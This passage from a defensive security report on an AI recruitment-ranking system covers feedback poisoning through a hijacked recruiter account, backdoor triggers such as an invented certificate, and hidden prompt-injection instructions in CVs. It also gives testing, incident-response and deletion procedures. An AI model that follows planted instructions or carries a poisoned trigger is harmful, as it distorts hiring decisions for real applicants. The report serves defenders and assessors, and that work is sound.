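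For the third row, software can compare how often a phrase appears in all applications with how often it appears in the top ten. The invented certificate might appear in 0.2% of applications but 6% of top-ten places. A real qualification, such as a nursing licence in applications to a hospital, might show the same thirtyfold difference, so someone has to check whether the certificate exists.

### When feedback trains the next version

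Retraining on recruiters' decisions gives an attacker another way to poison the model. Someone who takes over a recruiter's account can mark weak CVs as good matches whenever they contain a chosen phrase. In the fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to create a backdoor. At five false marks per working day, one account would produce 90 in 18 days. Those researchers planted their examples directly and taught a different task, so their numbers are only a rough guide here.

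NSA says that feedback needs the same security as training data, and that developers must verify and validate the model again whenever they add feedback. The company should collect feedback in batches, because a model that updates after every click leaves no time for checks. It should record who gave each piece of feedback and limit how many examples one recruiter or employer can contribute. Before release, it should compare the new version with the old one on records labelled by trusted staff.

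The AI Act's duty on feedback loops addresses a related problem. A poisoned ranking affects who gets interviewed, and the results of those interviews can then seem to confirm the ranking, even without a further attack. The company therefore needs some decisions that the system did not influence.

The company could show recruiters 5% of applications in random order and without scores. Suppose 200 applicants list the invented certificate, and recruiters would interview 20% of them on merit but 80% when the poisoned ranking puts them first. Recruiters would interview about 152 of the 190 applicants they see with scores, and the next model would learn from those decisions that the certificate matters. They would interview about two of the ten they see without scores. If the certificate really justified an 80% rate, the chance of two or fewer interviews in ten would be below one in 10,000. After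 finding this gap, the company can exclude the distorted decisions from retraining.

### Which changes need a new test

ETSI advises Developers to treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests (5.4.1-2). This is only a recommendation, and the standard does not define "major". But the requirement to test every system before release (5.2.5-1) arguably covers updates too. The company should decide in advance which changes require new tests, so that staff don't have to argue about it under pressure.

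| Change | What could go wrong | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|
| New training data or feedback | Poisoned records; worse treatment of some applicants | Data checks and the full set of release tests |
| New base model | Earlier results no longer apply; an old adapter may not fit | Intake checks and the full set of release tests |
| New system prompt | The model may follow hidden instructions that it used to ignore | Injection tests with filters on and off, plus the reference CVs |
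| New tool or permission | A successful injection can do more damage | A revised threat model and attacks in an isolated environment |
| New library, text extractor or compression | Outputs shift, or hidden text gets through | Reference CVs and hidden-text tests; full tests if scores change |

An engineer can change a system prompt in a minute, so the change is easy to overlook. ETSI recommends keeping an audit log of these changes (5.2.4-3).

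Giving an AI system a new tool, such as access to a calendar or mailbox, can change its risks without changing the model. This fits poorly with the AI Act, which tacitly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). The company should therefore test even changes that might be too small to require a new legal assessment.

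Full testing takes time, and attackers can exploit a known flaw while the laboratory works. A rough comparison can help the company decide whether to install a patch before full testing. Patching first is better when

$$h\,d > q\,b$$

where $h$ is the number of applicants harmed each day that the flaw stays open, $d$ is the number of days that full testing takes, $q$ is the probability that the patch introduces a serious new fault, and $b$ is the number of people that fault would harm. If 50 applicants a day lose out and testing takes ten days, waiting harms 500. A small repair to the text extractor might have a 5% chance of causing a fault that harms 2,000 people, for an expected harm of 100, so the company should patch first. For a retrained model with a 30% chance of such a fault, the expected harm is 600, so it should test first.

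The numbers will be guesses, but they show why a model and a software library need different rules. Even an urgent patch should pass a short test on the reference CVs and go to one employer before the others. The company then runs the full test within a fixed number of days and withdraws the patch if it fails. In the meantime, the company can often reduce $h$ by switching off the vulnerable feature.

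ETSI requires System Operators to tell End-users before they update a model (5.2.3-4). It also recommends previews and versioned interfaces that let System Operators evaluate a change (5.4.1-3). The company should set an end date for each old version, or some employers will keep using one with a known flaw.

### Responding to an incident

ETSI requires Developers and System Operators to create, test and maintain an incident management plan and a recovery plan (5.2.2-5). If a recruiter reports the problem with the invented certificate, the company suspends the ranking. If the system can act in other software, the company also cancels its access tokens and any pending messages. Before restoring anything, staff copy the logs, model file, prompts and settings, because reinstalling the system could destroy the evidence.

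Next, the company has to find a known good version. It now knows the suspected trigger, so it can run the same CVs through every old version, with and without the certificate. The newest version that shows no difference is a candidate if it also passes the current security tests. An old model may be free of the backdoor but still have an injection vulnerability that engineers have since fixed.

To find the cause, engineers change one thing at a time.

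| Check | Result | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the running model's hash with the release record | The hashes differ | Cloud host, administrator accounts or the update process |
| Compare the system's score with what the recruiter sees | The scores differ | The integrator or the employer's software |
| Fine-tune a fresh copy of the downloaded model on trusted records only | The certificate still helps | The downloaded model, or another component |
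| Fine-tune again without one labeller's or one employer's records | The certificate no longer helps | Those records and whoever supplied them |

There may be more than one cause, so the company should keep investigating after a positive result. If the evidence points to a partner, the company should suspend that partner's access before asking the partner questions, because an intruder may be reading the partner's email.

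Legal reports to the authorities have their own deadlines. ETSI also recommends helping End-users and Affected Entities to limit the effects of an incident, through a process agreed in contracts with End-users (5.3.1-3). For the ranking system, the most useful help is a list of every vacancy for which the faulty version ranked applicants. Employers can then reconsider the applicants they rejected, at least where the job is still open.

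### Deleting the system and what it learned

ETSI requires a Developer or System Operator decommissioning a model or system to involve the Data Custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details" (5.5.1-2). The provision does not specify a deletion method or mention model weights. A company that read it narrowly could delete the application records and leave the trained model on an old server.

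The asset inventory shows what else must be deleted: intermediate versions saved during training, adapters, compressed copies, system prompts, logs, test CVs and backups. The company should also cancel the system's accounts and keys in every employer's software. Partners need to delete their copies and any model they trained on the data, and confirm the deletion in writing. An employer that installed the system has its own copy of the weights, which the company may be unable to access. If that employer restores an old backup three years later, it will be running a model that nobody monitors or patches.

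Ordinary deletion often removes only the reference to a file and leaves its contents on the disk. The NSA recommends overwriting the data, using the drive's block-erase function, or destroying the key to encrypted data, which is called cryptographic erasure. The last method suits cloud storage and backups because nobody has to find and overwrite every disk. It works only if every copy of the data was encrypted and nobody kept another copy of the key.

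After retiring the system, the company has to keep some records, including the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. It may also need evidence if a rejected applicant later brings a claim. The company could keep one encrypted copy of the model for such claims, controlled by someone outside the product team and with a fixed deletion date.

Deleting the training data does not change the parameters $\hat\theta$ that the company computed from all $n$ records. To remove the influence of record $i$, it would need the parameters that training would have produced without that record:

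$$\hat\theta_{-i} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} L\big(f_\theta(x_j),\, y_j\big)$$

Retraining the model without an applicant's record is the dependable way to remove that record's influence from the weights. Until then, someone with the old weights could still try to extract text from a CV or work out whether a particular person's application was in the training set. The company should therefore protect the weights as carefully as the CVs and delete both.

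A retired model can also influence its successor. If the company trains a new model on the old one's rankings, the new model can learn to favour the invented certificate even though the old weights and the contractor's records are gone. The company should label any rankings it keeps with the version number of the model that produced them, so that engineers can leave them out of training data.

### Evidence an assessor should see

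The assessor can start by using a test account to submit a CV with a harmless hidden instruction, then asking staff to find it in the logs, identify every component that processed it and restore the previous version of the system. The documents below should match what happens.

| Evidence | What the assessor should find |
|---|---|
| Current permissions in employers' software | Access that matches the system's present tasks, with a reason for each permission |
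| Injection results for the running version | Success rates on CVs, with the number of attempts and any filters or markers in use |
| Review queue for flagged CVs | People who read the flagged CVs, and a count of innocent ones |
| Nightly scores of the reference CVs | An explanation for every change, linked to an update or an investigation |
| Feedback records | The source of each example, the model version behind it and whether the recruiter saw a score |
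| Change log with re-test decisions | Prompt and tool changes as well as new models, and a completed full test after each urgent patch |
| Report of an incident rehearsal | The time needed to suspend ranking, restore a clean version and list the affected vacancies |
| Disposal file for a retired version | Deletion of weights, data, settings and backups, confirmations from partners and employers, and a dated reason for anything kept |
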